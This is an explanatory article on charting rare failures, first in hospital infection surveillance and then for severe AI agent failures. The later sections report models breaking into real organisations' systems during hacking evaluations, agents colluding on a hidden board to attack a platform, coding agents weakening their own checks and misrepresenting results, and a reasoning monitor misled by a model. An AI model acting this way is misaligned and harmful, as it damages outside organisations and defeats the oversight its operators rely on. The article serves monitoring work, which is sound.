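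The gamma distribution lets the operator give the old record less weight than new evidence. Suppose the old version had 30 failures in 300,000 tasks and the new one has had four in its first 20,000. The operator could keep the whole old record, discard it, or scale it down to a tenth, which leaves three failures in 30,000 tasks.

| Treatment of the old record | Failures and tasks counted | Estimated rate per 10,000 tasks |
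|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 34 in 320,000 | 1.1 |
| Keep a tenth | 7 in 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Discard it | 4 in 20,000 | 2.0 |

The estimates differ by almost a factor of two, and four failures are too few to show which is most accurate. How much of the old record to keep depends on how similar the two versions are, and the operator has to judge that from what changed in the software.

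## What has charting rare events achieved in hospitals?

Hospital teams have used charts of rare events to show that infections became less frequent after a change in care. There is much less evidence that these charts detect a worsening early, or that charting alone makes patients safer. A large French trial found fewer deaths after surgery in hospitals that received control charts, but those hospitals also received training and regular meetings, and their charts were ordinary p-charts rather than g-charts or t-charts.

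### Days between catheter infections

Patients in intensive care often need a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. In 2002, a 14-bed intensive-care unit at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had a rate of catheter-related bloodstream infections 44% above the national median, and its staff began an improvement project that November. Ogrinc, Mooney and colleagues (2008), in *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines*, present the project's chart as an example of good analysis.

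The baseline ran from January 2000 to October 2002 and contained 39 infections, on average 27 days apart. The team called its chart a g-chart, although it counted days instead of catheters. The three-sigma upper limit was 109 days, and no baseline gap exceeded it. The team concluded that the infections came from the ordinary process of care, so only a change to that process would reduce them.

From 1 November, nurses filled in a one-minute checklist whenever a doctor inserted a catheter. It recorded whether the doctor had washed their hands, used a full set of sterile barriers and had enough experience or supervision. Staff also took an online course, and managers gave them monthly reports of the results.

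The first infection after the start came on day 55. The previous one had been 58 days before the start, so the gap was 113 days, just above the limit. The team took this as a sign that the project was working and told the staff. It was weak evidence, because more than half of the gap was before the checklist existed. At the baseline rate, the unit had about a one in eight chance of going 55 days without an infection.

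The next gap, of 233 days, was much more convincing, since only about one gap in 5,000 would be that long at the baseline rate. It also exceeds the stricter probability limit of about 178 days. The team didn't need to wait for the infection that ended the gap, because the count passed 109 days in mid-April 2003 and 178 days in late June.

The unit had six infections over two years, compared with 25 in the two years before. If the rate had stayed the same, a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 2,300 times. The official rate, which also included catheters inserted by other departments, fell less, from 7.0 per 1,000 catheter-days in the two years before the project to 3.8 in its last six months.

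The infections almost certainly became rarer, but the chart can't show why. The unit had no comparison group. Patients may have become less vulnerable or kept their catheters for less time, and nurses may have looked after the catheters better once they were in place. Ogrinc and colleagues warn that background trends in health care can look like the effect of a project. An infection control practitioner at the hospital told VUMC's news service that the unit had moved from the middle of the national ranking to the top 10%. If so, infections fell by more than any general trend, though this is the hospital's own account.

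The checklist also gave the team information much faster than the infections did, producing 630 records in two years while the chart gained six points. When the use of full sterile barriers declined in early 2003, the records showed that doctors often left out the drape that covers the patient. The unit began buying catheter kits that included a drape, and use of the barriers gradually recovered.

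### Operations between deep infections in Norway

Walberg and Brustad (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, describe how Vestre Viken, a Norwegian trust of four hospitals, plots the number of operations, rather than days, between deep surgical infections. They introduced the g-chart to reveal clusters of infections and to give hospital leaders results that were easy to understand.

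Their baseline is a moving average of 30 earlier observations. It leaves out the latest ten, so a recent run of infections can't immediately distort the standard used to judge it. This keeps the chart up to date without a long fixed baseline, but a lasting rise in infections eventually becomes the baseline. If infections become twice as common and nobody notices, the new gaps begin to enter the average after about ten infections and make up all of it after about 40. A chart of single gaps with the limits described earlier has less than a one in five chance of detecting a doubling within 40 infections.

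Walberg and Brustad conclude that the g-chart can reveal a problem early, but they give no infection counts and no example of a signal. Their abstract is evidence that a hospital trust finds the chart useful for reporting, but not that the chart has detected anything.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can separate the effect of charts from background trends. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 French surgical departments to receive control charts and 20 to continue as usual. They compared 155,362 patients who had digestive surgery in the two years before random assignment or the two years after the charts arrived.

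The risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the hospitals with charts than in those without (95% interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event avoided for every 114 patients. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the odds of an outcome improved more in the hospitals with charts.

| Outcome within 30 days | Share of all patients | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any major adverse event | 11.2% | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) |
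| Death in hospital | 1.5% | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) |
| Intensive care stay | 5.7% | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) |
| Further operation | 4.5% | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| Severe complication | 4.2% | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.07) |

The trial tested a whole programme, in which a surgeon and a colleague from each hospital attended training days, put up the charts in the operating room, led team meetings and drew up an improvement plan. The pairs reported an average of 20 changes to care each. The benefit was larger in the nine hospitals that followed the programme most closely, but those hospitals may also have been better organised in other ways.

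The charts were p-charts with one point per quarter, and each type of operation had its own set. An average hospital had about four deaths a quarter across seven types of operation, so a typical chart of deaths would have averaged about half a death per point, like the weekly chart of the agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Such charts can hardly detect a change in the death rate, so the meetings and the changes to care probably explain more of the fall in deaths than any statistical signal does.

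*Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a review, reports that signals of deterioration became 40% less frequent and signals of improvement almost four times as frequent, relative to the control hospitals. Charts should show this pattern if care improved, but it doesn't show whether the charts helped anyone to stop a deterioration sooner.

An American trial came closer to testing that. Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021), in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, studied 237,704 operations in 29 community hospitals, of which 0.82% led to an infection. They divided the operations into 105 clusters, each a group of procedures at one hospital. An average cluster had an infection about every two and a half months. All clusters began with the usual surveillance, and the researchers then added control charts to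 them in stages, in random order, over three years.

The charts led to 104 formal investigations of rising infection rates, while the usual surveillance led to 25. Yet infections did not become rarer. The rate was 0.87% with charts and 0.79% without, a ratio of 1.10 with a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.30, which is consistent with a reduction of at most 6%.

The investigators examined 502 infections and found at least two lapses from recommended practice in 90% of them. Without the same figure for uninfected patients, it is unclear whether the lapses caused the infections or were simply common. The number of infections examined is also nearly two thirds of the total recorded under chart surveillance. The charts may have signalled so readily that many of the increases they flagged were due to chance, or the hospitals may have found real problems and failed to fix them. Baker and colleagues favour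 the second explanation, concluding that the charts found important increases but that telling hospitals about them did not reduce infections.

The trials also differed in what followed a signal. The French teams had trained leaders and a plan for changing care, while the American hospitals mainly received investigations and feedback. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier multicentre trial in which control charts reduced infections caught in hospital, so the American result doesn't settle whether the charts work.

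### Charts in English board papers

Many English hospitals have not used control charts in the quality and safety papers that their boards regularly receive. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at 30 randomly chosen hospitals, only 72 of the 589 charts in these papers (12%) were control charts, and 14 boards had none. A 2021 review of every hospital in England found no control charts in the board papers of 75 out of 217.

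A National Health Service programme called Making Data Count built on the findings from the 30 hospitals and began training hospitals in November 2017. Board members train for about 90 minutes and analysts for up to a day. Kudrna and colleagues compared ten hospitals that took the training with ten similar ones that did not. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. But the trained hospitals had chosen to take part and already used more control charts. The results also varied widely. One hospital went from no control charts to 72%, while two continued to use none.

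Schmidtke and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 15 hospitals that had been slow to adopt the charts. Use rose by 29 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 30 in those still waiting for training. The researchers suggest that control charts were spreading across England anyway, or that the programme's public materials had reached the untrained hospitals. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from −34 to +52 points.

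Neither study measured whether patients became safer. The spread of control charts also does not mean that hospitals are charting rare events well, because the analysts' training concentrates on the individuals chart, which is a poor choice for gaps between random failures.

### Why the reported successes are improvements

Published g-charts typically show an improvement, as the catheter project's does. One reason is that a g-chart detects a fall in the failure rate much better than a rise. Another is that teams often start a g-chart because they are about to change something and want to see whether it works.

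Teams also have more reason to write about projects that succeed. Suppose 100 hospital units each try a change that does nothing, and each plots its next ten infections on a three-sigma g-chart. Every gap between infections has a 1.8% chance of exceeding the upper limit, so about 17 units will see at least one false signal of improvement. If only those units publish, readers will find 17 successes and no failures. Ogrinc and colleagues ask authors to report problems and failures as well as benefits, but their checklist can't help with projects that nobody writes up. The 233-day gap and the fall from 25 infections to six are too extreme to explain this way, but a report that rests on one gap just above a three-sigma limit could easily describe a change that did nothing.

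Hospitals may also be reluctant to publish worsening results, such as rising infections, since even recording lapses in care worried one hospital. At Vanderbilt, risk managers didn't want records of poor hand washing or missing supervision in patients' permanent files, so the team printed the checklist in two layers and blacked out those answers on the copy that stayed with the patient.

Neither the catheter project nor the Norwegian abstract reports a worsening that a g-chart signalled. The closest case came in the catheter project's second year, when the unit had four infections in six months. The team looked for a pattern in the bacteria, catheters, doctors and insertion sites, found none, and reminded nurses about daily catheter care. Infections then became rare again. Staff noticed the cluster themselves, because the chart had no working lower limit and four infections was still fewer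 than the seven or so expected in six months at the baseline rate. Even at the unit's new, lower rate, about 7% of six-month periods would have four or more infections by chance, so the cluster may have been due to chance.

Heart procedures done through an artery in the groin provide a clearer case of a hazard caught. *Time-series and risk-adjusted control charts* (Groves, Brennan and Matheny, 2013) describes how statistical process control and an investigation of causes linked internal bleeding to the devices that seal the artery when doctors had punctured it too high. Hospitals used the finding to train staff and change their practice. Groves and colleagues don't say which chart gave the signal, but the methods they recommend for such monitoring add up evidence over many patients, as a CUSUM does. They also insist that every signal be investigated, because a signal can suggest a cause but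 not confirm it.

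## Can severe failures of AI agents be counted well enough to chart?

An operator with complete records could count its agents' severe failures well enough to chart them, but the counts AI companies have published so far are not good enough. A hospital that charts surgical infections has a medical definition of an infection and a list of its operations, and infected patients usually come back for treatment. A chart of agent failures likewise needs a fixed definition of failure, a count of the opportunities for failure and a reliable way to notice failures. The failures also need to be independent of one another.

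### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest published count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests their hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

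It found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions for each run said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

- In four runs of one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
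- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

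Six failed runs in 141,006 is a rate of one in 23,501. But four of those runs hit the same company, so Anthropic reports three incidents, a rate of one in 47,002. Someone could also argue that the open connection was the only failure, since every incident depended on it.

| What counts as one failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run that broke into a real system | 6 | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
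| An incident | 3 | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| The fault behind the incidents | 1 | 1 in 141,006 | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 |

The first row has the narrowest interval but is the least trustworthy. If Anthropic had run the exercise with the real company's name 1,000 times, and failures were independent and came once in 23,501 runs, the chance of four or more failures would be about one in 8 million. The four failures were not independent, because the runs shared a model, an exercise and an open connection.

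The interval for the three incidents shows the uncertainty better, but its upper end is 14 times its lower end. It also assumes that all 141,006 runs were equally risky. If only 600 runs had used the three affected exercises, the failure rate would have been one in 100 in those runs and zero in the rest. Closing the connection would then remove nearly all of the risk, and the old rate would be useless as a baseline for the next month's runs.

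The count soon rose to seven runs and four incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. The total excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

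Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case as severe as the four. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than one in 47,002. The rate is lower because the larger total includes many transcripts in which Claude had little chance of breaking into anything, not because Claude was safer.

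The four incidents also involved four different models. A separate gap chart for each model would therefore have no points at all.

### Other published counts

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents has covered far more work, tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did). It has raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If it covered 20 million trajectories, there was about one moderate alert per 20,000, and by the rule of three the rate of highest-level alerts is probably below one in 6.7 million.

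A gap chart of the highest-level alerts would be empty. A chart of the moderate alerts would have plenty of points, but the gaps it plots would depend on how readily the monitor raises an alert as well as on what the agents do. The count of zero highest-level alerts also covers only coding agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

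After an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Its notice does not give the number of runs, and without that number a count of zero sets no upper bound on the failure rate.

At the other extreme, severe misbehaviour is common in everyday coding work if the definition is broad enough. Researchers in 2026 had a language model grade about 8,600 real coding sessions. The agent seriously weakened a check on its own work in 1.9% of them, for instance by removing a rule that required a human to approve its code, and seriously misrepresented what it had achieved in 1.8%. At one session in 53, a weekly p-chart would work well and a chart of gaps would be unnecessary.

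Those percentages are hundreds of times higher than the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's tests, but they don't show that coding agents are that much more dangerous, because they count different acts. The denominators also differ. Many of the coding sessions had no review process for the agent to evade, so the rate of evasion among sessions where it was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

### What counts as a failure

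Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems is a good definition of failure, because two people reading the same record would usually agree on whether it had happened. Some cases are still ambiguous. The malicious package ran on 15 systems and could count as one failure or 15. The research model scanned thousands of real systems but broke into only one, and a broader definition might include the scanning. An operator can decide these cases either way, provided it does so before starting the chart.

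A definition that depends on the model's motives is much less stable. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). Its main reason was that Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic later decided that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Clearer signs that the environment was real did little to change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. This change in judgement would have raised the count on a chart of alignment failures from none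 to several, with no new runs.

Averaging severity into a score causes a different problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a list of constraints for each agent, such as never exposing personal data, and have a language model check every task for violations. Each violating task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is

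1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity and two high-severity violations in 1,000 tasks. One per cent of tasks have a violation, the average severity is 0.4, and the score is 0.996. Another agent with four high-severity violations and no others in 1,000 tasks also scores 0.996, although it has twice as many severe failures.

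Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a tail phenomenon, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. A gap chart should include only high-severity violations. The list of constraints is still useful, because it fixes in advance what counts as a violation.

### What counts as an opportunity

An operator can count an agent's work in tasks, sessions, hours or tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. If every task took 50 tool calls, a chart of tasks and a chart of tool calls would signal at the same failure. A rate of one failure in 10,000 tasks would be one in 500,000 calls, and the control limits would also be 50 times larger.

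The choice matters when the amount of work in a task changes, and for agents it is changing quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed between October 2025 and January 2026, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

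Rare failures may well come from those longest stretches. The runs that broke into real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the transcript that Anthropic analysed from Opus 4.7, the model first came across the real company at its 1,816th action, so a run that ended after 1,000 actions could not have failed this way. If users give an agent longer jobs, its failure rate per task will rise even if its rate per action stays the same.

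Counting hours, as aviation does, allows for this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from the American regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But an hour is a less consistent unit for software than for an aeroplane. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast, and an agent that switched to it could take more actions per hour and so have more chances to fail.

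The choice also depends on who keeps the chart. A company that runs its own agent can count tasks, but a company that supplies the model to others often can't, because it receives separate requests. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls instead. It also could not tell whether a customer's agent was acting in the real world or in a test, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts were tests. A chart of this traffic would mix real failures with tests until someone can separate them.

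Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, and about 0.8% of them (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This share could help to define an opportunity for failure, though it is not a failure rate, since the customer presumably wanted most of those emails sent. An agent that fails once in a million calls fails about once in 8,000 irreversible calls if all its failures are irreversible. Counting only irreversible calls also keeps an agent from appearing safer just because it starts to read many more files. But some severe failures begin with a harmless-looking step, and a break-in may consist of many calls that look reversible.

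An even narrower unit would be a situation that tempts the agent to fail. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious file or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated examiner was trying to provoke the models, so these figures are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give.

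The failure rate for ordinary work is the share of tasks that contain such a situation multiplied by the failure rate within it. If one task in 10,000 contained one, Mythos 5 would fail about 0.8 times in 10,000 tasks and Opus 5 about 0.3 times. If users gave Opus 5 such tasks between two and three times as often as they gave them to Mythos 5, the two models' overall rates would be equal. Anthropic doesn't know how often these situations arise in real use, so nobody can yet convert its percentages into a baseline rate.

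### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose an operator notices a share d of severe failures, and the chance of noticing one doesn't depend on when it happened. A task then produces a recorded failure with probability d × p instead of p. The gaps between recorded failures still follow a geometric distribution, but their average rises from 1/p to 1/(d × p). If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and its operator notices half of the failures, the agent will appear to fail once in 20,000.

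A constant d does limited harm. The operator estimates the baseline from recorded failures, so the limits scale with the gaps between them and the false-alarm rate stays correct. But the chart takes longer to detect a change, because half the failures go unrecorded. Checking only a sample of an agent's work has the same effect, because failures in the rest also go unrecorded.

A changing d is much worse. The chart won't show a doubling of the failure rate if the share noticed falls from 80% to 40% at the same time. If the operator improves its monitoring and the share rises from 40% to 80%, the chart shows a doubling that hasn't happened. Both changes are likely when the operator most wants a reliable chart. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched much harder than before, and its count of incidents went from none to four.

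Measuring d is also hard because there are so few known failures to test a detector on. Anthropic found that its automatic approval system for Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the first three incidents, but that result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 9% to 99%. The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

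The chance of noticing a failure, d, may also depend on the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was a simulation. It caught the others. If models that behave worse also argue more persuasively, d falls as p rises.

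Operators also cannot rely on victims to report the damage, the way hospitals can rely on patients. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Some failures come to light only after a long delay. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, while 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks missed them. A person caught about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the agent's output.

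One of those failures began when a badly encoded character caused an error message. The agent mistook the message for news and confidently reported to the user a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that it had made up. In another part of the system, 67 checks had passed for months because a mistake had left them with nothing to run, so d was zero for the faults they were meant to catch.

Few of these incidents were severe by the standard used here. Wu also studied a single system, classified the incidents himself with the help of an AI model, and included only silent failures that someone had eventually found. The 70% therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of agents in general. His range of delays is still useful, because nothing suggests that severe failures are always found sooner. The earliest break-in in Anthropic's first report went unnoticed for about three months, and the January one for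 more than six months.

Delays in finding failures make the most recent part of a chart look too good. The average number of undiscovered failures is the failure rate multiplied by the average delay. If an agent fails every two weeks on average and each failure takes four weeks to find, an average of two failures are missing from the chart at any time. The operator sees a long and growing gap since the last recorded failure and may mistake it for an improvement.

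The operator also has to choose whether to plot the date each failure occurred or the date it was discovered. Anthropic found its first three incidents on one day, 24 July, so a t-chart by date of discovery would have shown two gaps of zero and falsely signalled that failures had suddenly become frequent. Plotting the date of occurrence avoids this, but the operator must redraw the chart whenever someone discovers an old failure.

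### False positives

With hundreds of thousands of tasks to check, an operator has to rely on an automatic detector, and the detector will sometimes flag a harmless task. If it catches a share d of failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe tasks, the rate of flagged tasks is

d × p + f × (1 − p)

If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, and a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe tasks, then in 100,000 tasks the detector flags nine real failures and 100 safe tasks. The table shows how these counts change if the agent's failure rate doubles, or if the detector instead wrongly flags a slightly larger share of safe tasks.

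| Situation | Real failures flagged per 100,000 tasks | Safe tasks flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Failure rate doubles | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| False-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11% | 9 | 110 | 119 |

Doubling the failure rate raises the number of flagged tasks by only about 8%. After 100,000 tasks, that is an increase of nine, which would be hard to see because chance alone makes the total vary by about ten either way. A CUSUM of flagged tasks would need about five times as many tasks to detect the doubling as a CUSUM of perfectly recorded failures. The operator also couldn't tell a doubled failure rate from a tiny change in the detector, which any update to the detector might cause.

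False positives would outnumber real failures unless the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about nine safe tasks in 100,000. This limit gets stricter as failures get rarer. If an agent fails once in a million tasks, the detector must wrongly flag fewer than one safe task in a million.

The usual remedy is to investigate every flagged task and chart only the confirmed failures. This removes the false positives, but missed failures still go uncounted. In this example, people would examine about 12 flagged tasks for each real failure they found, or 1,090 per million tasks, which a company could manage.

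Counting severe failures gets harder as there is more agent work to check. In its largest search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and this flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. That was too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those, people would have had 920 cases to read in addition to the four real incidents. Each extra stage of filtering can also miss a real failure, so the operator has to test the whole chain, for example by hiding known failures in the records and counting how many it catches.

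### Failures that come together

Gap charts assume that failures are independent. This assumption fails when similar dangerous tasks arrive together, or when one fault affects many runs. Differences between tasks don't break it by themselves. If some tasks are 100 times as dangerous as others but arrive in random order, each new task still has the same overall chance of failure, and the gaps remain geometric. Rabanser and colleagues stress that agents also behave differently when they repeat the same task. This randomness doesn't break the assumption either.

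Suppose an agent still averages one failure in 10,000 tasks, but its failures come in clusters. About once in 50,000 tasks, a faulty tool or an ambiguous instruction causes five failures within a few tasks of each other. Each cluster contains gaps far shorter than 27 tasks, the limit used earlier for a g-chart designed to detect only deterioration. That chart therefore gives a false alarm with every cluster, or once in five baseline gaps instead of once in 370.

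The same record also produces false signs of improvement. The gaps between clusters average 50,000 tasks, and about 27% of them are longer than the upper probability limit of 66,000, when only 0.135% should be. The agent would appear to get worse, then better, then worse again, although the causes of failure arrive at a constant rate.

Clusters also cause more false alarms on a CUSUM. A limit that gives one every 370 baseline gaps when failures are random would give one about every 18 when they cluster.

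Clusters also make a failure rate look more certain than it is. A record of clusters is worth roughly as much as this number of independent failures:

(total failures)² ÷ (sum of the squared cluster sizes)

The six runs in Anthropic's first report came in clusters of four, one and one. A rate based on them is about as uncertain as one based on 6² ÷ (4² + 1² + 1²) = 2 independent failures. The four runs that attacked the same company did not communicate. They failed together because copies of one model in the same situation are likely to do the same thing. Severe cases of evading checks in the coding sessions were also clustered. Almost half came from one user, perhaps because that user's instructions contained unusually explicit rules about review.

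Agents that do communicate can fail together in large numbers. METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An operator that counted each agent as an opportunity would have recorded 700 failures almost at once. Adding them to a baseline of 30 failures in 300,000 tasks would make the estimated failure rate about 24 times higher, which would hide any later doubling of the ordinary rate. By the formula for clusters, those 730 failures would carry about as much information as one independent failure.

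It is better to chart such events by counting incidents, because the gaps between incidents are much closer to independent. The attack then adds one point, as does the incident in which four runs attacked one company. But a chart of incidents looks the same whether an attack involves one agent or 700, and it might not change at all if agents began to cooperate in their failures. An operator therefore also has to record the size of each incident, on a second chart or in a list.

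A chart also needs a rule, set before the first failure happens, for which failures belong together. Grouping by target would give four incidents in Anthropic's tests, while grouping by cause might give one, since the same kind of misconfiguration left the internet connection open every time. Cause is the more natural unit, because engineers repair causes. But nobody knows the cause of a failure until someone has investigated it, so a chart that groups by cause can change weeks after the operator has drawn it. Grouping by target and date is cruder, but the operator can do it on the day of the failure.

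## How long would it take to notice that an AI agent had become more dangerous?

If an agent's severe failures became twice as frequent, a Bernoulli CUSUM would signal the change after about 15 failures, on average. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day and normally fails once in 10,000 would take about 75 days to reach 15 failures at the doubled rate. These figures come from applying delays that statisticians have calculated for patients and machines, not from studies of agents. They also assume a favourable case, in which the operator knows the baseline rate and notices every failure at once, and failures don't cluster.

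### From patients to tasks

In the hospital comparison by Neuburger and colleagues, the CUSUM took 750 patients, or 7.5 baseline gaps, to detect a doubling from a baseline rate of 1%.

For rare failures, the detection delay measured in baseline gaps hardly depends on the failure rate. Each failure raises the trace by the same amount whatever the rate, and the safe tasks in an average baseline gap lower it by a total of about 1. If failures are 100 times rarer, the gap contains 100 times as many safe tasks, and each one lowers the trace by a hundredth as much.

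Bourke gives almost the same delay for machine breakdowns, 7.1 baseline gaps with a false alarm every 150. When he converted one of his charts from elapsed time to a count of items with a 0.5% baseline, the delay changed only from 12.6 failures to 12.76.

The table shows how long a CUSUM would take, on average, to detect a doubled failure rate.

| Tasks per day | Baseline 1 in 1,000 (7,500 tasks) | Baseline 1 in 10,000 (75,000 tasks) | Baseline 1 in 100,000 (750,000 tasks) |
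|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 days | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 days | 75 days | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | 18 hours | 7.5 days | 75 days |
| 1,000,000 | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |

An agent that is ten times safer needs ten times the workload to reveal a doubling in the same time.

Individual delays vary widely around these averages. Under a standard approximation for how a CUSUM's trace climbs, an agent with an average detection delay of 75 days would trigger the alarm within about 65 days half the time and take 140 days or more about one time in ten.

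### The failures that come first

An agent that fails at twice the baseline rate has, on average, 15 severe failures in 7.5 baseline gaps of work. It would have had 7.5 at the baseline rate, so the deterioration causes about half of them. The total doesn't depend on the workload or the baseline rate, but a busier agent reaches it sooner.

If each failure is a deleted customer database, 15 customers lose their data before the chart signals. By then the operator will also have investigated 15 incidents and may well have found a shared cause. The chart is more useful when the failures have nothing obvious in common and each one looks like bad luck on its own. Neuburger and colleagues similarly expect very large changes at hospitals to be clear in the raw data, while smaller lasting ones can go unnoticed or be disputed.

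Larger rises take fewer failures to detect. For a tenfold rise, the delay formulas give a delay of about 0.42 baseline gaps, or about four failures. The formulas are rough for rises this large, but Bourke's more exact calculation also gives 4.2 failures.

The next table uses his figures for an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day with a baseline error rate of 1 in 10,000. It compares them with the figures for a chart that judges each gap separately. Both charts give a false alarm every 150 baseline gaps, and each CUSUM is designed to detect the rise in its row.

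| Failure rate | CUSUM: failures before alarm | CUSUM: days | Single-gap chart: failures before alarm | Single-gap chart: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times baseline | 25 | 165 | 100 | 668 |
| 2 times | 14 | 71 | 75 | 376 |
| 5 times | 6 | 12 | 30 | 61 |
| 10 times | 4 | 4 | 15 | 15 |

The single-gap chart takes about a year and 75 severe failures to detect a doubling of the severe failure rate. With Bourke's settings, the CUSUM designed for a tenfold rise can signal after three failures within about 530 tasks, or four within about 3,300.

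A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would need about six failures to detect a tenfold rise, while one designed for a tenfold rise would need about four. Bourke also tested pairs of CUSUMs that run side by side, where a signal from either counts. If one chart is set for a doubling and the other for a fivefold rise, and each alone gives a false alarm every 500 baseline gaps, the pair gives one about every 302. He thinks the extra complexity will limit their use, but it matters much less for an operator whose software already logs every task than for a nurse with a paper chart.

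### How many false alarms to accept

The delays in the first table assume one false alarm about every 144 baseline gaps, which is 19 times the delay. At 1,000 tasks a day and a baseline of 1 in 10,000, that is one false alarm every 3.9 years. An operator that can tolerate more false alarms will detect a real rise sooner, and Bourke's figures for the same agent show by how much.

| False-alarm interval (baseline gaps) | Time between false alarms | Failures before a doubling is detected | Days before a doubling is detected |
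|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 days | 7.5 | 38 |
| 50 | 1.4 years | 9.9 | 50 |
| 150 | 4.1 years | 14.2 | 71 |
| 500 | 14 years | 19.7 | 99 |
| 2,000 | 55 years | 26.4 | 132 |

Bourke suggests choosing a row by comparing the consequences of each kind of mistake. In his example, an engineer weighs needless overhauls of a machine against the defective products it makes while a fault goes unnoticed.

The same reasoning applies to the agent. Suppose its failure rate doubles once every two years and the operator repairs it at the alarm. Lengthening the interval from 25 baseline gaps to 150 avoids about 1.2 false alarms a year, but it delays each real alarm by 33 days, so the deterioration causes about 1.7 more failures a year. The longer interval is therefore better only if a false alarm is worse than about 1.4 severe failures. A false alarm usually takes up some days of engineers' time, so a small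 operator should normally prefer the short interval.

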